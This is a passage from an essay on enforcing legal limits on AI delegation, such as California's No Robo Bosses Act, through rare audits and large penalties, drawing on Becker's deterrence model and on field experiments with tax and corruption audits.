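# Rare audits and heavy penalties as a way to enforce limits on AI delegation

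## Limits on AI delegation and the arithmetic of deterrence

A delegation limit is a rule, law or agreement that forbids handing certain decisions or tasks to an AI system. Most AI delegation, such as having AI sort email or draft letters, is lawful and uncontroversial. Enforcers can rarely tell from outside whether a person or a machine made a given decision, and watching everyone closely enough to find out would take a great deal of surveillance. Economists who study crime and regulation have long analysed a scheme that requires less surveillance, in which inspectors check only a few of those bound by a rule and the penalty for a violation is very large. It is often combined with reduced penalties for people who report themselves and payments to insiders who report others.

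Several limits on AI delegation already exist. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, specific legislation and explicit consent. Some machine-learning conferences forbid referees to let a language model write their reviews, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has penalised referees who broke the rule. On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

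The California law takes effect on July 1, 2027 and has two tiers, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The first bans employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system, which can be any process built on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation used in the decision. The second applies to employers who rely "primarily" on such a system, a term the statute leaves undefined. They must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, and must drop the result if the reviewer cannot corroborate it. The worker then receives a written notice. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!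 California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). California adopted limits for other occupations alongside the new law. Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) mentions a ban on lawyers handing core work wholly to AI.

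The everyday reason for such limits is that automated systems make mistakes about people. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who introduced the California bill, pointed to workplace-management software that had led to mistaken firings. His office quoted him as saying that workers had no safeguards against such harm.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more far-reaching reason. On its account, economies, cultures and states now serve human interests tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and paying customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to look after people to some degree. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes this dependence one task at a time, even if no AI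 system rebels and no single handover does visible harm. Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, and perhaps fail, when their rivals cede decisions to AI, and states that rely on human officials face similar pressure from other states. Delegating gives an actor an advantage when others hold back and keeps it from losing ground when they delegate. People could eventually lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under, and those institutions may stop providing for them.

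Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical analogy. They point out that states living on oil revenue answer less to their citizens, which is some evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters, but not that AI will end that dependence. One remedy they propose is mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. However, they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the reason to get around it, and countries that adopt limits alone may lose out to countries that do not. It is also doubtful that requiring a manager to sign off on dismissals gives humanity much control over the economy. A legislator does not need to settle that question, since preventing wrongful dismissals is reason enough for the rule, and the rule is equally hard to enforce whichever reason is given for it.

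Game theorists call this kind of incentive a social dilemma. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that draws on older research, Dasdan (2025) lists five conditions for one: many independent actors, a choice that harms others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, a worse result for everyone when all defect, and obstacles to enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employers can each gain $200,000 a year by delegating dismissal decisions, and that each one who does so costs every other employer $500. An employer is then $200,000 better off delegating than abstaining, however many others delegate. But if all 1,000 delegate, each gains $200,000 and bears $499,500 of harm from the rest, a net loss of almost $300,000. Every employer would therefore sign an agreement to abstain, but would then have a reason to break it. A penalty that cancels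 the $200,000 gain removes that reason, provided that violators can be found.

### Why violations are hard to see

A dismissal letter looks the same whether the manager read the file, spoke to the worker's colleagues and reached a view, or clicked "approve" ten seconds after a scoring program picked the name. The paper trail is also the same if the manager adds a sentence about having reviewed the evidence, and a language model can write that sentence too. Referees' reports and clinical notes raise the same difficulty.

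Finding algorithmic management software at a workplace is little evidence of a violation, because the California law does not ban these tools and nearly every large employer has one. ITPro cites a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool in place, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. The violation is that a person gave the tool's output too little thought, which happens in private, in a few seconds, across a very large number of workplaces.

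Victims bring many other wrongs to light, but they are less help in enforcing limits on AI delegation. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them, as in a breach of contract, and that there is a case for public inspectors and prosecutors when victims do not. A dismissed worker knows who dismissed her but not whether a person made the decision, so she cannot tell whether she has grounds for complaint. The California law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a dismissal, the employer, which holds the evidence, has to show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the duties of review and notice. The rule does not help when an employer conceals the system and sends no notice.

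An enforcer could in principle remove the uncertainty by monitoring the decisions. For every employer under the rule, it would need to record what managers read, how long they spent on it and what they typed, then compare this with the personnel files. This would intrude on both the managers and the workers whose files and messages passed through the system. In the same session, California's legislators instead restricted some workplace surveillance through a separate law, AB 1883. Starting January 1, 2027, it forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer a worker's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system.

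Whoever held such records would also have power over everyone in them. Kulveit and colleagues, who share this worry, expect AI to make state surveillance more pervasive and accurate while reducing the state's need for human officers, who can refuse an order. They also warn that using the state to correct the economy may simply move the problem into the state. People could not read records on that scale, so the enforcer would probably have AI systems read them, and a rule meant to keep people in charge would then depend on a large new delegation to AI.

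### Becker's calculation

The theory behind the lighter scheme comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, reprinted from a 1968 article), Becker assumed that people break the law if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. His definition of crime included tax evasion, white-collar offences and traffic violations.

Write G for the gain from a violation and F for the penalty. Write p for the detection probability, the chance that a given violation comes to light in a given period, whether through an inspection, a tip or some other route. With probability p the violator ends up with G − F, and with probability 1 − p the violator keeps G. The average of the two outcomes is

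p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

The product pF is the expected penalty. A risk-neutral actor cares only about the average, and so regards a 1% chance of losing $100 as no better or worse than a certain loss of $1. Such an actor complies when pF exceeds G, or, rearranged, when

F > G / p.

An employer might gain $200,000 a year by letting an AI system alone make dismissal decisions that the law reserves for a person. In this example, the inspection rate (the share of those bound by a rule whom inspectors check in a given period) is 2% a year, and an inspection of a violator has an 80% chance of finding the violation. The annual detection probability is therefore 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, or 1.6%, and the penalty has to exceed $200,000 / 0.016 = $12.5 million to deter the employer. Confiscating the year's gain as well would lower that threshold only to $12.3 million. An employer who violated the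 rule every year would have roughly an 85% chance of going undetected for a decade, so deterrence depends entirely on a penalty that most violators never face.

Any two combinations of detection probability and penalty deter a risk-neutral employer equally well if multiplying the probability by the penalty gives the same result. The table applies this to the example, assuming that 10,000 employers fall under the rule and that an inspection costs $5,000. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

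| Inspection rate | Detection probability | Penalty must exceed | Inspections a year | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | $250,000 | 10,000 | $50 million |
| 50% | 40% | $500,000 | 5,000 | $25 million |
| 10% | 8% | $2.5 million | 1,000 | $5 million |
| 2% | 1.6% | $12.5 million | 200 | $1 million |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | $50 million | 50 | $250,000 |

Deterrence is the same in every row, and the last column is where they differ. Becker made the comparison precise by adding up what offences cost society:

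L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpFO.

Here O is the number of offences, D the damage they do net of what offenders gain, and C the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments, where b is the cost of each unit of punishment to society as a whole. For imprisonment, b is above 1, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner suffers. For a fine, b is about zero, because the public receives the money the violator loses, apart from the expense of collecting it. If the enforcer cuts p and raises F in the same proportion, pF stays the same and risk-neutral offenders commit as many offences as before. The damage and the cost of punishment therefore don't change, but C falls. The enforcer can repeat this step, and Becker concluded that against such offenders the loss is smallest when p is close to zero and F is correspondingly high.

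*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives a smaller example of the same trade-off. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both carry an expected fine of $1,000, but the second needs much less enforcement. On Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the enforcer should keep raising the fine and lowering the detection probability until the fine reaches its maximum, which they suggest interpreting as everything the violator owns.

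Their standard formula sets the optimal fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so anyone whose gain exceeds the harm goes ahead and pays, on average, for the damage. Economists count that as a good outcome, but a delegation limit is usually a ban. A legislature that reserves dismissals for people normally wants no employer to delegate them, however much the employer would gain. The expected penalty must then exceed the largest gain any employer could make by delegating. An employer who stands to gain $2 million must face a penalty of more than $125 million at the same odds of detection. If better AI systems double what an employer saves by delegating, they also double the penalty the enforcer needs. This puts in dollars the point Kulveit and colleagues make about circumvention.

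When everyone complies with a ban, nobody is punished, so a heavier penalty burdens no one. Polinsky and Shavell show that for rules that punish only those who fall below a standard, such as a duty of human review, the cheapest way to secure compliance is to combine the highest possible sanction with the lowest detection probability that still deters. This result holds whatever people's attitudes to risk, but it depends on the enforcer never punishing anyone by mistake.

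Actual penalties can be far from these numbers. The California law sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. At a detection probability of 1.6%, the expected penalty is $8 for each unlawful dismissal, and the employer in the example would have to make 25,000 of them in a year before the expected penalties matched the $200,000 gain. On its own, the $500 penalty would do very little to deter employers, but public prosecutors can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, and National Law Review expects employees to try to bring claims on behalf of their colleagues under another California statute.

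Becker did not recommend rare inspection for every kind of offender. He reported a common belief among judges that the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence, and he cited two studies of seven American felonies whose results usually fitted it. In his model, this pattern means that offenders enjoy risk. For such offenders, reducing the chance of detection and raising the punishment in proportion leads to more offences, and the best policy sets both at moderate levels. He also corrected Jeremy Bentham's rule that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. The rule holds if the probability of detection is fixed, but an enforcer who can choose both probability and severity should often raise both as the offence becomes more harmful. That would be a reason to inspect hospitals more often than, for example, conference referees. The felony studies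 do not show whether employers also enjoy risk.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Deterrence depends on what the employer believes the odds of inspection are, and the true figure of 1.6% matters only as far as it shapes that belief. An employer who has never met an inspector may think the chance is zero, and one who has just read about a huge fine may greatly overestimate it. Most of the evidence on how often inspectors must visit before people take the threat seriously comes from research on tax evasion, where governments have run rare audits for decades.

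A $12.5 million penalty also requires an employer that has the money and a court willing to take it. A small firm may be worth less than a tenth of that. Becker conceded that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when punishments are very severe. Raising the penalty would then make convictions harder to get, and the saving on inspections may disappear. Past some point, a larger penalty therefore stops adding deterrence, and a rule that binds thousands of small employers may reach that point early.

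If the scheme works, the 200 inspections a year find no violations, and cutting them looks like an easy way to save $1 million. Employers can foresee this, so the threat weakens if they think the inspector would rather not inspect, even before anyone cuts the budget. Reports from colleagues can raise the chance of detection without more inspections. Suppose that colleagues in the personnel department had a 3.4% chance each year of reporting the employer in the example. The total chance of detection would rise to about 5%, and the penalty needed would fall to about $4 million. This is why proposals for rare inspection so often include rewards for whistleblowers and leniency for violators who come forward, and it raises the question of how well those two measures work in practice.

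The example assumes that inspections never find a violation where there is none. Suppose instead that one in a hundred inspections of compliant employers wrongly reports a violation. If all 10,000 employers comply, the 200 inspections still produce about two false positives a year, each carrying a $12.5 million penalty. Polinsky and Shavell observe that the risk of mistakes can lead people to spend too much on precautions. Here, employers might give up even lawful software to be safe. Punishing very few people very heavily also gives the enforcer a lot of say over who is punished, and if the choice looks arbitrary or falls mainly on the weak, people may stop regarding the rule as fair.

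The employer in the example has no scruples. Becker allowed for scruples with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he noted that a rise in law-abidingness would reduce offences at any given odds and penalty. Many people obey a rule they think reasonable even without inspections, and for them $12.5 million is far more than the enforcer needs. But their willingness to obey may depend on what they think everyone else is doing. An employer who believes that rivals are quietly delegating has a commercial reason and an excuse to follow them. An agreement among companies or states has no police force behind it, so it depends even more than a statute does on confidence that others are complying. A handful of inspections a year may not provide that confidence.

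## How often to inspect, and what rare audits have achieved

The standard model of tax evasion comes from Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), which applied Becker's reasoning to a taxpayer deciding how much income to declare. The taxpayer pays tax on the declared income. With some probability, the tax office audits the return, finds the undeclared income and charges a penalty on it.

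Allingham and Sandmo set the penalty as a share of the undeclared income. In a short 1974 note, Shlomo Yitzhaki objected that tax laws commonly set it as a share of the evaded tax. In the original version, a higher tax rate makes evasion more profitable relative to the penalty, but it also makes taxpayers poorer and perhaps more cautious, so evasion could rise or fall. In Yitzhaki's version, the penalty rises in proportion to the tax, so only the effect on caution remains. A higher tax rate should then reduce evasion, which many economists found odd.

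His version also makes the odds easy to work out. Write p for the audit rate, the share of returns that the tax office audits in a year, and s for the surcharge on top of the evaded tax. Compared with paying honestly, a taxpayer who evades $1 is $1 better off with probability 1 − p and s dollars worse off with probability p. The average gain is

(1 − p) − ps = 1 − p(1 + s).

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited fewer than 1% of individual tax returns in recent years, and its surcharge is 75% even for fraud. With an audit rate of p = 1% and a surcharge of s = 75%, a taxpayer can expect to pay 1.75 cents for each dollar of tax evaded, for a net gain of 98.25 cents. Evasion stops being profitable only when the audit rate reaches 1/1.75, or about 57%.

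Ordinary caution does not close the gap. Someone with an income of $100,000 and a tax rate of 30% keeps $70,000 by declaring it all. Declaring nothing gives a 99% chance of keeping $100,000 and a 1% chance of keeping $47,500. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, a person is indifferent between keeping their income and tossing a coin that either doubles or halves it. The coefficient would have to exceed 6.5 before this taxpayer declared any income, and most economists regard values that high as implausible.

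People evade far less tax than this reasoning predicts, since it implies that nearly everyone should evade nearly everything. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites IRS estimates that individual filers underreported their taxes by an average of $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed.

### Why most people pay

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax agency that tested whether most taxpayers are unwilling to cheat or unable to. From a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers, the agency thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. Because the taxpayers had no warning when they filed, the audits measured evasion as it ordinarily happens. The following year, the agency sent randomly chosen people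 in both halves letters threatening an audit.

The audits found an evasion rate of about 0.3% on income that a third party had already reported to the tax office, such as wages reported by an employer or interest reported by a bank, and around 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report about 95% of all income in Denmark, so total evasion was small. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes the low evasion of rich countries more to this flow of information than to moral reluctance to cheat.

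The result largely supports the economic model. A Danish employee who leaves out part of her salary faces a detection probability close to 100%, because a computer compares her return with her employer's report. The 1% audit rate has almost no effect on that probability. The model does worse on self-reported income, where detection is unlikely but people still declared more than half. Scruples may explain some of that. The true evasion rate is probably also higher than 40%, since an auditor cannot find cash income that left no trace.

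Dina Pomeranz found the same pattern among firms in Chile. *No Taxation without Information* (2015) describes an experiment in which the tax authority mailed audit threats to randomly chosen firms that paid value added tax. The threats mainly changed how firms reported their sales to final consumers, and had little effect where a paper trail already existed. Business customers want invoices because they can deduct the tax, and each invoice gives the authority a second record of the sale. Final consumers have no such reason to ask for one.

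### Who keeps a record of AI delegation

Enforcing delegation limits therefore depends heavily on whether anyone other than the employer has a record of the decision. Some kinds of AI delegation leave one. When an employer rents dismissal software, the vendor's servers store the scores, the time of each one, the account that opened it and often the manager's response. A conference's submission website records when a referee downloaded a paper and when the review arrived. If the referee pasted the paper into a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's provider may have the conversation.

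Other kinds leave no records outside the employer's premises. For example, a large employer can write its own scoring program, and a small one can use an office computer to run an open-weight model, which is a model its developer has published for anyone to download.

Even a good outside record proves less about a dismissal than a wage report proves about income. A wage report contains the number the taxpayer must declare, whereas the vendor's log contains a score and a click, and the legal question is whether a person thought about the case in between. The log can show a complete absence of review, as when a manager approved forty dismissals in six minutes or never opened the files. That would catch the most obvious violators, at least until they learned to open each file and leave it on the screen for a while.

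The record-keepers' interests also differ. An employer gains nothing by hiding its workers' wages from the tax office and usually deducts them as a cost. A software vendor that reports its customers will lose them to one that doesn't, so the law would have to bind every vendor, and some customers would still switch to software they run themselves. Danish taxpayers evaded tax mainly on income that nobody else reported, and employers would probably delegate to AI where nobody else reports it.

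Partial records would still greatly reduce the penalty needed. If vendors' reports gave the enforcer in the running example a separate 30% chance of noticing the violation, the total chance of detection would rise from 1.6% to about 31%, and the penalty needed would fall from $12.5 million to about $640,000. No affordable increase in the number of inspections would have as large an effect.

### Raising the odds in the field

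Where no outside record exists, the enforcer has to rely on inspection, and several experiments have measured what happens when inspection becomes more likely. The cheapest way to raise the odds is to send people letters. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) studied 1,724 randomly selected Minnesota taxpayers whom the state had told by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Those with low and middle incomes paid more than a control group, and the increase was much stronger among people with business or farm income, who had more opportunity to evade. High-income taxpayers, however, reported sharply less. Slemrod and his colleagues suggest that wealthy people with advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer. A corporation with a legal department might treat an inspection of its dismissal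 procedures the same way.

Some recipients of the Danish letters learned that the agency would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half the people in their group. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010), the earlier working-paper version, reports that the letters raised self-reported income and that the effect grew with the stated probability.

Benjamin Olken ran the best-known experiment with actual inspections. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covers more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken had the government tell a random group of villages, before construction started, that it would certainly audit their projects. To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, estimate what the materials and labour had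 cost, and compare that with what the village had claimed. About 28% of the spending was missing in the unaudited group, and the guaranteed audits cut this by 8 percentage points.

That is a substantial reduction, but it took a 25-fold increase in the audit rate, and most of the theft continued. One reason is that the auditors mostly found procedural lapses and seldom had enough evidence for a prosecution. Polinsky and Shavell make the probability of punishment depend on the resources spent on proving liability as well as on finding violators. Inspectors of human review would also have trouble proving liability, because they would mostly be reading paperwork that the employer wrote. Officials on audited projects also adapted by giving more of the jobs to their relatives.

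Brazil offers evidence on inspection rates closer to those of a rare-audit scheme. Starting in 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with municipalities being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20%. Corruption also fell in municipalities whose neighbours had been audited, especially where local media could carry the news. Using a model of politicians' choices, they attribute most of the decline to fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences, and less of it to voters.

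*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) studied how the risk of an audit, rather than a past audit, affects local officials. For a limited period, Brazil's government raised the annual audit risk of a randomly chosen group of municipalities from around 5% to around 25%. The share of local purchasing contracts with irregularities fell by 15 to 20 percentage points, and the whole fall came from irregularities involving mismanagement or corruption. The higher risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health care or on whether officials followed the rules of a cash-transfer programme. Auditors can check whether an official invited three bids more easily than whether a clinic treats its patients well. The formal part of the duty to review a dismissal, such as sending the notice, is probably like the contracts, but the careful thought the law also requires is more like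 the health care and so harder to audit.

None of these experiments tested the pure scheme, which combines an inspection rate of 1% or 2% with an enormous penalty. They raised the odds of inspection to 25%, 50% or 100% and left the penalties unchanged. They are good evidence that people respond to higher odds, but they provide very little evidence about whether a huge penalty can make up for a low inspection rate.

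### After the inspector leaves

Taxpayers change their behaviour after an audit, and how long the change lasts affects how many inspections an enforcer needs. In the Allingham–Sandmo model, however, an audit has no effect on the next year's return, because the taxpayer already knows the odds of an audit and the penalty.

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) used random audits of more than 53,000 British returns and found that audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The increase lasted longer for stable income, such as pensions, than for income that varies from year to year. For the United States, *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) estimates that audited people's higher payments in later years bring in at least three times as much as the audit itself. With those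 payments included, each extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12.

Both results come mainly from in-person audits. The IRS conducted over 80% of its individual audits in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it conducted about 85% of them by post, partly because an in-person audit costs $6,418 on average and a postal one $564. Beer and colleagues compared the two kinds using about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers, of whom just over 3,000 had an in-person audit of their 2014 return and almost 14,000 had a postal one. Because the IRS picks people who look suspicious, the researchers first reweighted the unaudited group to match the audited one on more than 200 variables, including the agency's own risk score, and then compared how reported tax changed in each group.

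The effect of an audit depended on when it began. When a face-to-face audit began before the taxpayer had filed the next return, reported tax rose by 42%, or about $2,500, on average over the following two years. When it began after that return, the rise was about 21%. Postal audits that began late raised reported tax by 26% in the first year after the audit, while those that began early lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. About half of all postal audits begin early. The pattern was similar for returns for each year from 2010 to 2013.

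Beer and colleagues could not explain the fall, though they think its cause is psychological. Differences in the tax issues that the letters raised do not account for it, and the decrease came mostly from people who reported no taxable income or were in the top income quartile. Laboratory subjects sometimes cheat more straight after an audit, as though they thought another was unlikely so soon. Researchers call this the "bomb-crater effect", after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters. Earlier work by the same group found that audits can also reduce compliance when they fail to detect existing evasion. Someone who cheats and passes an audit learns that the inspector can miss violations. In the running example, an inspection misses a violation one time in five.

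The comparison was not randomised, and a risk score can't capture everything that made an examiner suspicious. The warning still matters for delegation limits, because the cheapest way to inspect 10,000 employers is to write and ask for their dismissal records. An employer that had delegated everything could send back tidy paperwork, hear nothing more and feel safer than before.

A small inspection budget goes further when inspections have lasting effects, but the gain is limited. If an inspection kept an employer honest for five years and 2% of employers were inspected each year, just under 10% would have had a visit in the past five years. The rest would need some other reason to comply.

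### Random and targeted inspections

Olken's audits and the Brazilian lottery did not depend on suspicion, whereas tax offices mostly audit returns that look wrong. There is good evidence that targeting suspicious returns finds more.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a random half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did, and the regulator reserved its serious penalties for extreme polluters, so most of the extra visits posed no threat of a serious penalty. When inspectors followed their own judgment, half of the plants received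 less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and her colleagues estimated from a model that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience and could sometimes see the smoke. An enforcer of a new limit on AI delegation would start with neither advantage, so it would need random audits to learn how common violations are and what they look like. Random audits are how the Danish researchers could measure evasion. An enforcer that visits only the employers it suspects will miss violations by those it wrongly trusts. Random selection is also harder to predict and leaves less room for officials' prejudices. Over time, inspectors could learn from the random cases which signs matter, such as dismissals that follow a software score within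 minutes, or a single manager who signs an improbable number of letters. The enforcer could then target most of its visits and keep a small random share to check its assumptions.

Audits can be targeted by type of claim, without suspecting anyone in particular. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an enforcer who chooses an audit rate for each kind of claim. One example is the Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays a monthly benefit to Americans with assets below $2,000. A false claim is worth the benefit it brings minus the audit rate for that claim times the penalty. In equilibrium, people tell the most profitable lie if it is worth more to them than the truth, and are otherwise honest. The enforcer therefore needs higher audit rates for the claims that bring the most, unless the penalty grows with the claim.

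Das and colleagues mention two penalties that differ in how they grow with the violator's gain. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times the value of the illegal sales. At ten times, a 10% audit rate makes the violation worthless on average, however large the shipment. Virginia charges a driver who evades a road toll the toll plus up to $100. At the maximum, a 5% audit rate is about enough for a $5 toll, but a $50 toll needs a rate of 33%. California's penalty of $500 per unlawful dismissal doesn't grow with the employer's gain, so the dismissals that save the most money need the most inspection.

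For dismissals, this approach suggests heavily auditing employers who claim to use no automated system, since that claim frees them from every duty of review and notice. An enforcer can also set the audit rates in advance. Das and colleagues prove that adjusting them after seeing what people have claimed brings no advantage. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each person is too small to shift the overall pattern, which would be doubtful for an agreement among five AI companies.

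### Inspecting past violators more often

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) proposed another way to ration inspections, based only on each firm's record. An agency inspects firms on a watch list often and all others seldom. A firm that fails an inspection goes on the watch list, and it can get off the list by passing one. Harrington offered this as an explanation for why most plants in the United States in the 1980s seemed to comply with environmental rules most of the time, even though agencies rarely inspected them and fined them even less often.

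The running example shows how a watch list can strengthen a capped penalty. Suppose that courts will not allow a penalty above $1 million. With a single inspection rate, the enforcer would have to inspect 25% of employers a year for the expected penalty (0.25 × 0.80 × $1 million) to match the $200,000 gain. Suppose instead that it inspects the ordinary list at 2% and the watch list at 13%, and releases an employer from the watch list after one clean inspection. An employer on the watch list wants to return to the ordinary list, where it can delegate again at little risk. If it discounts the future at about 5% a year, returning is worth a little over $900,000. Failing an inspection costs it both the $1 million penalty and the lost release, a little over $1.9 million in total. With a detection probability of 0.13 × 0.80, or 10.4%, the expected loss just exceeds $200,000, so the employer complies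 for as long as it is on the watch list.

Harrington's scheme needs about 320 inspections a year for 10,000 employers. It makes about 11% of them comply at any given time, while spreading the same 320 visits evenly would make none of them comply. The other 89% keep delegating, and every employer that leaves the watch list starts delegating again. An enforcer could keep employers on the list longer, which would increase compliance but require more visits. Either way, the scheme gets partial compliance from a limited penalty, and a legislature that wants a real ban would need something more.

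Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) measured a real version of this in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can designate a repeat offender a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until the plant resolves its violations. They estimated a model of when plants invest in cleaner equipment, then simulated what the plants would do if the agency stopped escalating. With fines held constant, pollution damages would rise by 164%. This figure comes from a simulation and covers escalating fines as well as escalating inspections. Inspectors can also measure a plant's emissions, whereas a watch list for employers would work only if inspectors could tell whether a workplace was following the rules or had just prepared well for the inspection.

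### What a single rate leaves undeterred

An enforcer with no records or signals to go on has to inspect everyone at the same rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyzes the effect of doing so for an institution, such as a lender, that scores applicants, some of whom can fake part of their application. In the paper's example, an applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, which costs 0.6 on a scale where acceptance is worth 1, or by overstating assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught costs another 2. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%, so raising the chance of detection from 5% to 10% would have no effect.

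But people differ in how much they lose when caught. If they all gain the same amount by cheating, a single audit rate deters only those who would lose at least Becker's threshold, the gain divided by the detection probability. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an enforcer weighing the value of each deterred cheat against the cost of audits will set a rate that deters only the people with the most to lose, unless audits are very cheap. Some remaining cheating therefore doesn't mean the audits have failed. The threshold in the running example is $12.5 million. A national retailer with that much money and a reputation to protect would comply, but a family firm with $300,000 in the bank would not.

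The result assumes that what people stand to lose is unrelated to what they stand to gain. Large employers probably gain more from delegating dismissals because they dismiss more people, so the dividing line may not separate large employers from small ones as neatly. A lender can also tolerate people who aren't deterred more easily than the parties to an agreement can, because those parties may copy the violators.

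Ebrahimi and Franceschetti identify another difficulty for enforcers who vary their inspection rates, which is that someone with several ways to cheat stops only when all of them are too risky. An employer might delegate through licensed software, an outside consultant who uses AI, or a chatbot on a manager's phone, and heavy inspection of the first would move the delegation to the other two. They prove that, with a fixed number of inspections, finding the best combination of routes to close is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. That difficulty disappears if the enforcer can buy as many inspections as it likes at a set price each.

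### The odds people believe in

The Danish taxpayers declared more income after an audit, and Kleven and colleagues infer that the audit had changed their estimate of the odds of being caught. But people may not notice that they have been audited. In a survey of Americans audited by the IRS, cited by Beer and colleagues, most of those audited face to face acknowledged the audit, while most of those audited by post said they had never had one. About 40% of people who receive a postal audit notice, or the later demand for payment, do not respond.

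It is less certain whether people respond to the probability of an audit or only to the thought of one. The Danish effect grew with the stated probability, but *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from an experiment with 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay. The tax authority wrote to the firms about audits, and for some it varied the audit probability and penalty rate that it quoted. Firms that received a message about audits paid more tax, but the increase did not vary with the quoted figures as the Allingham–Sandmo model predicts. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the messages frightened the firms, which then largely ignored the probabilities. The results may differ because the Danish letters announced audit probabilities of 50% and 100%, far above what a firm would normally expect.

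If the Uruguayan firms are typical, an enforcer gains more from making inspections vivid and widely known than from doubling an inspection rate of 2%. Corruption also fell in the neighbours of audited Brazilian municipalities, which is consistent with this. But this deterrence would be fragile, because it would depend on news reports, gossip within the trade and whether employers knew anyone who had paid a penalty.

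## How large a penalty can be and still work

The audit experiments raised the odds of inspection without changing the penalties. A scheme of rare inspections relies instead on the penalty, which has to exceed $12.5 million in the running example. Economists who built on Becker's model found several reasons why raising a penalty can stop adding deterrence, or even weaken it, long before the penalty gets that high.

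### More than the violator can pay

A fine can't take more than the violator owns. Lawyers call someone who owns too little to pay the penalty "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that a party whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause takes too little care to avoid that harm. It also has little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

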